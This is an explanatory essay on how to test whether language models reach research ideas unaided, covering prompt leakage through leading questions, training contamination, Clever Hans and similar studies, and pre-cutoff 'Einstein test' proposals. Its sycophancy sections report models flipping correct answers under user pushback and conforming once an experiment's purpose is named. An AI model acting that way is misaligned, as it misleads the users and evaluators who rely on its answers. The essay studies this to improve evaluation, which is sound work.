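# Testing whether a language model can reach an idea without being led to it

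## What a test of independent idea generation is meant to show

A test of independent idea generation checks whether a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can arrive at a particular idea that nobody has given it. The evaluator chooses this *target idea* before the test, describes a problem to the model, and compares the model's answer with the target. People run such tests to find out whether language models can add something new to science. An idea that a good researcher has already had and thought worth pursuing is a firmer standard than the opinions of experts or other models on how novel the model's ideas look. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) points out that ideas that look novel do not necessarily lead to better research.

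Suppose an ecologist has an unpublished idea about why a certain songbird is disappearing from towns. She thinks street lighting makes the insects that the bird feeds to its chicks emerge too early in spring, so the food is gone by the time the chicks hatch. She asks a language model why the bird is in decline, and it lists cats, pesticides and a shortage of nesting holes. None of these is her idea, so she asks whether the problem might be food rather than predators or nests, and the model replies that towns have fewer insects. She asks whether the timing of the insects might matter, and it says that warm city air might bring them out early. She asks what else in a town, apart from heat, could change when insects emerge, and it suggests artificial light. When she asks what that would mean for the chicks, the model gives her whole explanation. She then tells her colleagues that the model came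 up with her idea.

That report is partly right, since the model did write the explanation and she never typed the word "light". But before the model reached it, she had ruled out predators, nests, the quantity of food and the heat, which she could do only because she knew the answer.

### Four abilities in one transcript

At least four different abilities could lie behind a result like hers, and a model can have some of them without the others.

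*Independent generation* means producing the target idea from a prompt that contains nothing the evaluator chose because they knew the idea. The ecologist's only evidence about this is the model's first answer, which missed the idea. That is weak evidence, because the model might produce the idea once in fifty attempts or once in a million. Wen and colleagues designed their method to give a lower bound on this "potentially tiny" probability. A low probability would not show that the model has no good ideas. Wen and colleagues note that a model may do well on its own by their measure while being very unlikely to produce any particular target, just as a competent writer would almost never produce a given page of somebody else's book word for word.

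Completion is the ability to fill in an idea from a partial description. The ecologist's later questions tested this ability, as does much published work. Wen and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks give the model keywords or the parent papers (the earlier work on which the target paper builds) and do not measure how much that help gives away. Completion can still be hard for a weak model, which may fail to say "light" even after learning that the answer concerns food, timing and something other than heat. If every model gets the same help, the scores can also be used to rank models, but they don't show how often a model would have reached the idea alone.

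Another ability is recognition, which means telling that an idea is good once somebody has stated it. When the ecologist asked whether timing might matter, the model needed at most recognition to agree, and a model that agrees with most suggestions would have said yes too. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives some idea of how well current models recognize good ideas. Six leading models graded the novelty of research ideas from submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and the researchers compared these grades with reviewers' ratings. When the reviewers had rated one idea 4 or 5 and another 1 or 2, the models' grades put the two in the same order about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Across a wider set of 18 models, the more capable ones did better.

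Language models' ability to judge ideas is real, but modest and rather fragile. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) kept one set of ideas fixed and replaced the human-written ideas it was compared against with ideas from five language models. The models acting as judges generally got worse. Those that had to choose between two ideas declined most, and in several cases did worse than chance. Whether a model can pick out its own good ideas is a separate question, and these results give no reason to assume it can.

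Development, finally, is working an idea out in detail, such as by deriving its consequences, designing the experiment or writing the proof. A model might do this very well with an idea it was given. If asked what follows if street lighting is to blame, it might propose comparing nests on lit and unlit streets, choose the species and calculate how many nests the study needs. That would be useful to the ecologist, but it wouldn't show whether the model could have thought of street lighting itself. Wen and colleagues separate having an idea from developing it by asking their models only for a research idea, without the paper's text or its exact results.

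### Contamination, leakage and the bit

An evaluator who wants to test independent generation can be misled in two ways, even if the model's answer matches the target perfectly.

*Training contamination* occurs when the target idea is already in the model's training data. For example, the ecologist may once have given a talk on street lighting, and the organisers may have put the abstract online. If the model then answered "street lighting" to her first question, the transcript would look like independent generation, and nothing in it would reveal the contamination. The usual protection is to choose an idea that first appeared after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date of the latest text in its training data.

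An evaluator who tests a recent model with a published idea should expect the idea to have been in the model's training data fairly often. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* gave models ideas from the conference submissions and asked them, without a search tool, for a work's title and authors that matched each idea. It flagged a case when the model named a work that was missing from the idea's own reference list and dated from the submission year or later. The six current systems triggered the flag on 55 percent of the submissions, compared with 13 percent for a group of four other models. These figures are rough because the check also flags a model that names a different paper or gets the name wrong.

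*Prompt leakage* occurs when the target idea reaches the model through the test's wording, materials or feedback. Any information about the target that the model receives during the test is a *hint*, whether or not the evaluator meant to give it. A file called "streetlight_draft" among the ecologist's uploaded documents would be a hint, as would a question with an oddly specific list of things to leave out.

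A model is probably most often led to an idea by a *leading question*, whose content or timing depends on the target idea and so makes that idea a more likely answer. Leading through timing is harder to spot than leading through content. Goedecke's *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* describes how people got a cryptographic breakthrough out of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. They apparently asked for a breakthrough and then came back every few hours to tell the model to keep looking for something important. Nobody involved had the answer, so "keep looking" could not point towards it. But if the ecologist says "keep looking" after the model answers "cats", and would not have said it after "street lighting", she has told the model that cats are wrong. Follow-up questions can reveal a good deal about the target in this way without containing any of its words.

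The information in a hint can be measured in *bits*. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, two bits settle a choice among four, and k bits settle a choice among 2 to the power k. Suppose that, without a hint, the model would be equally likely to name any of eight causes for the bird's decline, and that four of the eight have to do with food. If the ecologist reveals that the cause has to do with food, she supplies one bit, which halves the options and doubles the model's chance of naming the right cause from one in eight to one in four. Telling the model that the cause is street lighting would supply three bits. Real options are seldom equally likely, so the general rule is that identifying an answer to which the model gave probability p supplies −log₂ p bits. For a probability of 0.30, which Wen and colleagues use in an illustration, that is about 1.74 bits.

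### Why a led success predicts so little

A model that reaches an idea with help cannot be relied on to reach it without help. This matters because a researcher who does not yet have the idea cannot ask a question that leads the model to it.

Suppose a second ecologist, just as puzzled by the bird's decline, questions the same model, but street lighting has never crossed her mind. She reads about cats, pesticides and nesting holes and has no particular reason to ask about food instead. Even if she does, and then happens to ask about timing, the model offers warm city air. That is a good explanation, so she goes to measure temperatures. Nothing prompts her to ask for a cause other than heat, because only the first ecologist knows that heat is the wrong answer. The conversation that looked so impressive with the first ecologist would almost certainly have ended somewhere else with the second.

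Only a model's ability to reach an idea without being led to it predicts what the model adds when nobody knows the answer, which is when people would most like its help.

An evaluator can give the model a great deal of context, and even ask it several rounds of questions, as long as someone without the idea could have supplied the same context and questions. Scientists often narrow a problem down through follow-up questions, so forbidding them could make the test artificial. Suppose the second ecologist had counted insects and found plenty of them, but too early in the year. Telling the model this would narrow the possibilities about as sharply as the first ecologist's question about timing did. But she would have learned it from fieldwork and would have it in any real project, whereas the first ecologist asked about timing because he already knew the answer.

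A model's ability to complete a partial idea is also useful. A scientist who has most of an idea may get the rest from a model, and a test that supplies most of an idea is a fair guide to how often that will happen. The score is misleading only when someone reports it as evidence about whether the model can come up with the whole idea by itself.

### The dispute of 2025

In 2025, people argued publicly about whether language models had ever produced a new idea unaided. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, claimed that they had never done anything important. He wrote that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", despite all the text they had apparently memorised. He called this a crux, meaning that his wider view of the technology depended on it.

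Abram Demski, who also studies the theory of agents, turned the claim into a question on the forum LessWrong. He asked whether anyone could name an insight from a language model that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and was not available anywhere else. He had heard one possible example secondhand. A chemist was stuck on one step of a synthesis and had searched the internet without success. He eventually asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had found it online, but he could not find it anywhere, even once he knew what to look for.

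This is a better test than it looks, because the chemist did not have the answer and so could not leak it. Contamination is harder to exclude, since a failed search does not prove that the idea was absent from the training data. The larger problem is that Demski described the story as a rumour and was asking for someone to confirm it.

Demski thought it plausible, though not certain, that such insights existed. He suggested that models build a picture of the world from scattered information, and that this picture can contain things no single text states. He pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris. He acknowledged that people already knew the answer, so the experiment did not show a model producing knowledge that was new to everyone.

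The replies offered several cases. In one, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that OpenAI's model o1-pro had given him a novel idea for cancer immunotherapy. The person who posted this claimed no expertise to judge the idea and relied on Unutmaz's standing in the field. One reply cautioned that Unutmaz was an avid fan of OpenAI and an early tester for the company, and another asked whether the suggestions had worked. The report had no check beyond Unutmaz's own impression.

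Google's "co-scientist" system came closer to the ecologist's test. It had proposed five hypotheses to a team under the microbiologist José Penadés, and one of them matched a finding that the team had verified but not yet published. One reader objected that if a model offers enough hypotheses to someone who already knows the answer, one of them is likely to sound right. Another replied that this does not hold for every problem, since some answers are hard to guess and easy to check. Then a reader found an article reporting that the team had published a related finding and had fed it to the system. He concluded that the researchers had given it "a ton of clues". He also suspected the same of nearly every team then reporting amazing results. That was a guess, but he had a point about this case, because supplying a closely related paper is a textbook route for prompt leakage. The match is weak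 evidence of independent generation until someone works out how much of the answer could be inferred from that paper.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write millions of programs as part of an evolutionary search. A few of these programs constructed a cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) of size 512 in eight dimensions. No evaluator was steering the search towards an already known construction, but sceptics objected that the model was one component of a larger system, so it was unclear how much of the insight came from the model.

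People disagreed most about a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. The three reported that language models had suggested an interesting conjecture and, without having seen their proof of it, found a "clearer and more elegant" one. The models had also written many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians had picked out the good one. Wyeth was unpersuaded, partly because humans had proved the result first. The reader who had raised the example thought the insight belonged to both the mathematicians and the models. He argued that if people keep crediting humans with everything until a model can do the whole job alone, a gradual change will look like a sudden jump. That seems right as a matter of credit, but it does not settle what the models would have achieved without mathematicians to throw away the bad proofs.

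Wyeth said he would change his mind if a model proved any open conjecture in mathematics, provided that nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. In mid-2025 the sceptical view was still easy to defend. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (June 2025) reported no example of a language model making a new conceptual discovery, and predicted that it would be hard to work out afterwards how much credit a model deserved. As late as January 2026, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, said of novel discoveries, "I don't think models are there yet", in an interview that Slashdot summarised.

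The flat denial did not last much longer. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Goedecke described the year's run of mathematical results as a flood. By August OpenAI was reporting solutions to ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

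## How follow-up questions pass the idea to the model

The critics in these disputes usually suspected subtler help than a scientist typing the answer into the prompt. Much of that help can come through follow-up questions. A questioner can reveal part of an idea by naming a concept, narrowing the field, rejecting an answer or praising part of one, and can reveal more by choosing when to stop.

### Five channels

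Naming a concept is the easiest channel to spot. When the ecologist asks whether the timing of the insects might matter, she introduces a concept the model had not mentioned, and the model's next words depend on everything already in the conversation. The less likely the model was to raise timing unprompted, the more information her question gives it. If it would have done so in one conversation out of sixteen, her question supplies four bits. She can also give something away by naming a concept to exclude it. If she says "apart from heat", she implies that the answer probably resembles heat in some way.

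The questioner can narrow the possible answers without mentioning any part of the correct one. "Think about what happens before the chicks leave the nest" contains nothing about light or insects, but it rules out every cause that acts only on adult birds.

Rejecting an answer gives the model information, and how much depends on how likely the model thought that answer was. Suppose the model gave cats a probability of one half. Once the ecologist rules cats out, every other cause becomes twice as likely, so she has supplied one bit. If cats had been one of a million equally likely answers, ruling them out would have changed almost nothing. In practice, a model may well drop magpies and squirrels along with cats. Unlike a flat "no", "not quite" also suggests that the right answer is close.

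*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much it helps models to be told only whether their first answer was right. On questions with four options, all five models tested scored 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with this feedback than when they had to look for their own mistakes. A model can correct a mistake this way without any insight, because if it rules out its first answer and guesses among the other three, it will be right a third of the time.

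Telling a model that its answer is wrong should help most when few options are left, and *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports results that fit this. The experimenters told models when an answer was wrong but not where the mistake was. A correction method called Thought-ICS raised a small LLaMA model's score from 20 to 63 percent on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers can be any whole number up to 999, the score rose only from 7 to 12 percent. The tests differ in other ways too, so elimination is probably only part of the explanation.

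Praise for a partly correct answer is a hint that is easier to miss, because the model may have written every word of the idea first. Suppose it lists cats, pesticides, insects and nesting holes, and the ecologist replies that the insects sound interesting. She has picked one of four answers, which gives the model two bits of information if the four were equally likely. Asking for more detail about the insects and ignoring the rest would give it the same information. Wen and colleagues based their method of measuring guidance on this kind of choice. Their model offers the possible answers itself, and a guide that knows the target can only select among them.

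The last way an evaluator can supply the idea is by choosing when to stop. An evaluator who ends the conversation when the target appears has picked that answer out from all the others, and anyone who reads only the ending will think the model picked it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) examined this problem in experiments where models seemed to improve by reviewing their own work. Earlier researchers had used the correct answer to decide when the reviewing should end. When the paper repeated their procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on a common-sense test with five options per question. A program that kept the model's correct answers and otherwise made up to two random guesses among the remaining options would have reached about 88 percent. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, their accuracy fell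 on every test.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is one of 2^20 ideas, a little over a million, and the model is equally likely to produce any of them. The evaluator asks five follow-up questions, each of which divides the remaining ideas into eight equal branches and points the model to the one that contains the target. Each question supplies three bits, because 2^3 is 8.

| Follow-ups so far | Bits supplied | Ideas left | Chance of naming the target |
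|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 | 3 | 131,072 | 1 in 131,072 |
| 2 | 6 | 16,384 | 1 in 16,384 |
| 3 | 9 | 2,048 | 1 in 2,048 |
| 4 | 12 | 256 | 1 in 256 |
| 5 | 15 | 32 | 1 in 32 |

Together, the five questions make success 32,768 times as likely. Yet most people reading such a conversation would not think that any one question had given the answer away. Even after the fourth, the model still has 256 ideas to choose from.

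The evaluator can supply the last five bits without asking anything more specific. If she says "not quite" after each wrong answer and stops at the right one, a model that guesses at random among the 32 ideas, without repeating itself, will reach the target within 32 tries. Her replies have then singled out one idea of 32, which adds five bits to the earlier 15 and gives the 20 needed to identify the target. The model ends up stating the idea even though the evaluator never did.

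In a real conversation, a model may misread a hint, and its chances then rise by less than the table shows. A hint may also point to a branch that the model already favoured, and it then supplies fewer than three bits. But the example shows how a handful of mild questions can supply nearly all the information a model needs to reach the idea.

### Why the questioner need not notice

The ecologist can pass her idea to the model without meaning to. She reads each answer with that idea in mind, sees what is missing and asks about it. This feels to her like asking for more detail, but each question depends on the gap between the model's answer and her idea, so it gives the model information about the idea.

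She may also say that anybody could have asked each question, and she may be right. Somebody who had never thought of street lighting could easily ask about food. But that person would be unlikely to choose the right branch every time. In the worked example, a questioner who picked branches at random would choose the right one five times in a row in only one of 32,768 conversations. An evaluator who checks the questions one by one can miss that the sequence as a whole leads the model to the idea.

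People ask leading questions even when they are not testing a model. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined health conversations with chatbots, including a random sample of 75 messages asking for treatment recommendations. It contrasted leading questions, such as whether a particular drug will work for the patient's condition, with open ones, such as which drug would be best. It found leading questions notably often and warned that users can prompt a chatbot to agree with them without meaning to.

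### How models respond to what a user seems to want

A hint only changes the odds that the model will give the idea, but two tendencies of language models can turn a weak hint into a confident answer. One is *sycophancy*, the tendency to give answers that match what the user seems to want.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat. The models could reply only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options to cancel out the models' own preferences. When asked the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", models said yes 48 percent of the time on average. The strongly leading question "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement to 41 percent, while "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" raised it to 68 percent. When the user said they had chosen Luna and then asked the plain question, agreement rose by 24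 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Many recent models seem to resist a preference worded one pushy way but go along with it when it is worded differently. So an evaluator cannot judge how strongly a question leads a model by how pushy it sounds. The ecologist's tentative "might it be the timing?" could lead the model more strongly than a blunt "it's the timing, right?" Some of the difference may arise because almost any name *might* be the better choice. When Parikh used a wording that leaves less room for this reading, the gap between "maybe" and "right" shrank from 27 points to 21. These tests used personal decisions with one-word answers, though, and a research conversation gives a model far more room to disagree.

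Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied what happens after a model has given an answer, which is closer to the ecologist's situation. They gave eleven models short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had done wrong. Then they replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback from the user, changing nothing else. The difference between the two versions shows the effect of the pushback beyond that of asking again. They ran about 760,000 replays across this task and an arithmetic one.

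Some models changed their verdicts more when the user stated an opinion, and others when the user expressed doubt. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the doubt. Across the models, the ranking by response to opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by response to doubt. An evaluator who finds that a model keeps its verdict after "I think it's the timing" therefore knows little about whether it will do so after "are you sure?"

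Both kinds of pushback had much more effect on stories where the model's own answers had been divided. The difference was nearly 40 points for the opinion and a little less for the doubt, although Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift even on those stories. Follow-up questions probably have the most effect in tests of new ideas on open research problems, where a model will often have several candidate answers and no clear favourite. This is a large extrapolation, since the stories involved only two moral verdicts and a research problem can have a whole field of hypotheses.

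The other habit is inferring a question's purpose. Pupils do this when a teacher asks "anything else?" and they can tell she has something particular in mind. The question "What else in a town, apart from heat, could change when insects emerge?" is phrased like a riddle. A model trained on many riddles and exam papers could infer from this phrasing that there is one right answer, that the person asking knows it, and that the model should keep guessing.

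Direct evidence for this is thin, but Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows that knowing an experiment's purpose can strongly affect a model's answers. Bose adapted the Asch conformity experiment, in which actors all misjudge the length of a line and the experimenter watches whether the real participant goes along with them. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so in 83 percent of the critical trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment. It would give the correct answer and then switch to the group's. The figure was 39 percent on invented material with the same structure, and two Llama models' answers barely changed in either case. Bose stated the purpose outright, so the name may have worked as an instruction. Whether a model can infer a purpose from the form of a question remains to be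 tested. An evaluator should still avoid telling a model that she has a particular idea in mind, because that invites it to guess her idea instead of solving the problem.

### Clever Hans and the questioner who does not know

Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. In 1904 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He appeared to read, do sums and know the calendar. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed he had taught Hans to reason, and Hans sometimes answered strangers too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found out how Hans did it by asking questions that nobody present knew the answer to.

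In one test in *Clever Hans*, Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them. The horse Hans tapped the right number 98 percent of the time when the questioner had seen the card, but only 8 percent of the time when nobody present had seen it. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or unwillingness couldn't explain the failures. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered a second, and they asked for the sum. When neither man knew the other's number, Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

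Pfungst eventually noticed that the questioner's head jerked very slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw this. The jerk signalled only when to stop, but Hans did not need any idea of the answer, because he could keep tapping until the head moved.

The questioners did not know they were doing it. Pfungst later played the horse in a laboratory, tapping while 25 people concentrated on a number. He saw the involuntary movements in 23 of them, usually of less than a millimetre, and only a few noticed themselves moving. People he had told about the movements found them very difficult to hold back. Resolving not to lead the model is therefore a poor safeguard for an evaluator.

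A questioner who does not know the target works better. The ecologist can write down her idea, seal it, and give the problem to a colleague with similar training who has never heard the idea. The colleague may ask the model anything she likes. Someone else compares the answers with the target only after the conversation ends. The ecologist can also question a fresh copy of the model herself, much as Pfungst alternated his conditions. The difference between the two success rates then roughly shows how much she was leading the model.

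The questioner and anyone else who could give hints must not know the answer. Pfungst once asked the horse Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates, and Hans got four right. His keeper was standing nearby and, by his own account, knew the weekdays of those dates. In a test of a language model, hints could similarly come from a colleague who picks which papers to upload, or from an automatic judge that sends its verdicts back to the model.

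A real ability can still show up under such precautions. Rico, a border collie, seemed to know the names of more than 200 objects. Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues had his owner ask for objects that lay in another room, where nobody could give Rico a cue while he chose. He fetched the right one 37 times out of 40.

### Hints that people use without knowing it

Hans had little to do but watch. People who are really thinking about a problem can also get the decisive idea from someone else and sincerely report it as their own.

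In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two strings from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. He wanted them to tie a weight to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. About four in ten people found this solution without help. When people were stuck, Maier walked past a string and set it moving as if by accident, and many then found the answer in less than a minute. When he asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "it just dawned on me". Fewer than a third of the people who had used the hint mentioned the moving string, even when he questioned them persistently.

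So an evaluator cannot determine where an idea came from by asking whoever stated it. Maier could tell that the moving string mattered because he had recorded what he did and when the solutions came. A test of a language model likewise needs a complete record of the conversation and a comparison with attempts that received no hint.

A hint can help a lot without containing any part of the solution. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a puzzle about a tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one student in ten found it. Other students first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. About three in ten of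 them solved the puzzle. When the experimenters added that the story might help, about three in four solved it.

Those students already had the knowledge they needed. The hint only told them which part of it to use, but it made success about two and a half times as likely, which is equivalent to about 1.3 bits. Language models have learned from an enormous number of stories, so the question "is there something like this in another field?" could help them a great deal if the evaluator asks it only when the target is an analogy. As in Gick and Holyoak's design, the evaluator should run the test with and without the prompt that points to the relevant knowledge, and report the two success rates separately.

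In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand or arm of a disabled person who cannot speak, so that the person can type. Many teachers and parents adopted the technique in the early 1990s. Children who had never used language seemed to be writing fluent sentences, and the helpers were certain that they were not choosing the words themselves. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and his colleagues tested 12 people with autism and their helpers. They showed the disabled person and the helper pictures that the other could not see, and asked the disabled person to type what was in theirs. When the pictures differed, the typed answer never matched the disabled person's picture and often matched the helper's.

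Giving the two parties different information is a stricter check than keeping one of them ignorant, because it can show which party the answer comes from. An evaluator could do the same by giving another questioner a wrong but equally plausible explanation for the songbird's decline, such as traffic noise, and letting him believe it is the target. If the model reaches traffic noise with him and street lighting with her, the questioners are determining the answers. The test works only if the model is about equally likely to reach either idea by itself.

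### The defence from Plato's Meno

The best-known defence of leading questions is in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a two-foot square. The boy suggests sides of four feet, and Socrates gets him to see that this would make the area four times as large. The boy then tries three feet, which is still too long, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws the diagonals and asks about the areas they cut off, and the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal is the right size. Socrates claims that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions, which the boy answered with his own opinions.

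Even without Socrates' conclusion that the boy's soul had the knowledge before birth, his example supports a good argument. A teacher can draw the diagonal, but unless the boy grasps for himself that it cuts the square in half, he is only repeating words. On this view, the model still deserves credit for its answer to the ecologist's questions, because it still had to work out how light, insects and hungry chicks fit together.

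The argument needs evidence that the learner has seen the idea, and repeated agreement is not enough. It is more persuasive that the boy gave up two wrong answers once he had worked out the areas. Huang and Zhang challenged models' right and wrong answers to arithmetic problems and found that models differ in whether they rework the problem. Under most of the civil forms of pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, compared with 15 percent without pushback, and these calculations usually supported the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The ecologist could find out which kind of model she has by leading it just as firmly towards a false explanation. If it accepts that one too, its agreement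 about street lighting is very weak evidence that it has seen the idea.

If the model passes, the *Meno* argument supports the claim that it understands the idea, perhaps well enough to check and develop it, but not that it originated the idea. The boy did not think of the diagonal. He tried sides of four feet and three feet and got stuck, and then Socrates drew the line that solved the problem. With a questioner who did not know the solution, the boy might have stayed stuck. Every thinker depends on clues from somewhere, but Socrates chose these clues because he had the answer. Even about the boy's understanding, Socrates is more cautious than many of his admirers. He says that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy will need to go over the same questions many times before he really knows.

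### Neutral follow-ups

An evaluator can still use neutral follow-ups, such as "continue", "check your work" and "suggest five more explanations", which let a model go beyond its first answer without telling it anything about the target. A follow-up is neutral if the evaluator would have sent the same words at the same point regardless of the target or the model's previous answer.

The simplest way to avoid passing the idea to the model is to fix the follow-ups and the number of rounds in advance, then send every follow-up in every conversation. "Check your work" stops being neutral if the tester sends it only after wrong answers, since it then implies that the answer was wrong. A follow-up written in advance can still be leading if the tester wrote it with the target idea in mind, as in "Now consider the time of year". Using the same script for many unrelated problems is a good protection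 against this, because a line that helps with songbirds will look out of place in a conversation about batteries.

Neutral follow-ups can still change the result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, one round of unguided review cut GPT-3.5's score on a common-sense test from 75.8 to 38.1 percent. GPT-3.5 is old, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed up to 26 percent of its answers on the longer arithmetic problems when Huang and Zhang repeated the question without any pushback. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which answer will count. If she counts only the last one, she may miss that the model reached the target idea and then abandoned it. If she accepts the idea in any answer, each round is another attempt and she has to report it as one.

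A fixed script also cannot respond to what the model writes. If the model attributes the early emergence to warm city air, nobody will ask why the insects also emerge early in the coolest streets. Follow-up questions like that have to come from the colleague who has not heard the ecologist's idea, and the ecologist should stay out of the conversation until it is over.

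## Choosing an idea the model has not already met

Keeping the ecologist out of the conversation doesn't help if the model learned about street lighting and songbirds during training. The evaluator needs a target idea that is missing from the training data, and there are four possible sources: papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff, ideas nobody has published, old discoveries tested on a model trained only on text that predates them, and well-known ideas in disguise. Each can fail, usually without any sign in the transcript.

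### Recent papers and unpublished ideas

A paper that came out after the model's cutoff is the easiest target to find, and anyone can check what it claims. But its authors may have shared the idea in talks, abstracts or drafts a year earlier. The cutoff is uncertain too. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that even for modern models, the reported cutoff differs from the effective one, the date at which the model's knowledge ends. A company may also tune a finished model on newer text than most of its training data.

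Evaluators can reduce the risk that a model has already met an idea by choosing papers published several months after its training cutoff and by asking it to recall the papers' titles. The margin is hard to maintain, though, because new models appear every few months, and each may have been trained on the papers that evaluators used to test the one before. To compare several models on the same papers, evaluators need papers too recent to be in any of the models' training data.

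An unpublished idea avoids most of this, if it really is private. The ecologist may have forgotten an abstract that mentions it, or pasted her draft into a commercial chatbot. She should also give a dated copy of the idea to someone outside the test, so that others can tell whether she adjusted it after reading the model's answers. She can use the idea only once, because publishing a convincing report of the test means publishing the idea.

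The other weakness of an unpublished idea is that few people have checked it. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a test with 50 unpublished physics problems, of which an OpenAI model solved 49. Some of its answers differed from the experts', and when the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle mistakes in some of their own solutions. They could settle the matter by redoing a calculation, but if the ecologist is wrong about street lighting, it may take years of fieldwork to find out. Until then, she could give the model a low score for an idea that is better than hers.

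### The Einstein test

An evaluator who tests a model on an old discovery already knows that the idea is right and important, but needs a model that was not trained on it. In a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* called the proposal the "Einstein test". Hassabis meant it as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He thought today's systems would fail and that success was a few years away.

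The 1911 cutoff determines which parts of the idea the model has to find for itself. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, recounts that Einstein realised in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, but turned to the mathematics of curvature only in 1912. A good collection of texts up to 1911 would therefore include special relativity and some of Einstein's early thinking about gravity. That is fair, since Einstein had them too, but a successful model would have completed general relativity from about the halfway point. With a cutoff of 1906, it would also have to discover the link between acceleration and gravity.

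Zahavy thinks language models cannot produce this kind of thought. He argues that a model given the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, but could not have formed those assumptions itself. He offers an argument, not an experiment, so I would not treat the impossibility as established.

The argument does show that the most damaging hint would be to mention in the prompt that a person in free fall feels no weight. That would give the model the insight Einstein had in 1907 and later called his happiest thought.

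In a fuller version of the test, the developers first submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a breakthrough and compiles only what people knew before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it again during the test. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, but have to avoid stressing facts that look crucial only in hindsight.

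During the test, the system can request experimental results from a team of experts, who act as its research assistant and provide data that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If the equipment of the time could not have produced the data, the experts reply that the experiment is not feasible. The system may then design its own approach, and the team must have the experiment carried out. The run ends when the system claims success, rightly or wrongly, or gives up.

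Under these rules, the system chooses what to ask and the experts cannot stop it at a convenient moment, which removes some of the ways a questioner can pass on an idea. But every physicist knows about relativity, so the evaluator cannot bring in a colleague who has never heard the idea, as the ecologist could. An assistant who knows which experiment matters may be more willing to decide that it was feasible in 1905. It would be safer to mix in irrelevant requests and have historians judge them all without knowing which discovery is being tested.

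The description of the problem can also give away the idea. One suggested prompt for special relativity asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of a moving clock. But time dilation was Einstein's own concept, as Zahavy notes, and Poincaré had regarded the altered time in the equations as fictitious. A model trained only on text from before 1905 would learn from this prompt that moving clocks really run slow, which is a large part of the answer.

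### GPT-1900

Michael Hla has tried something like this on a small scale. His GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 text. Hla trained it further on physics texts and examples of good answers. He then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts so that it produces more like them. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the notes to one version, the aim was to have the model reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain.

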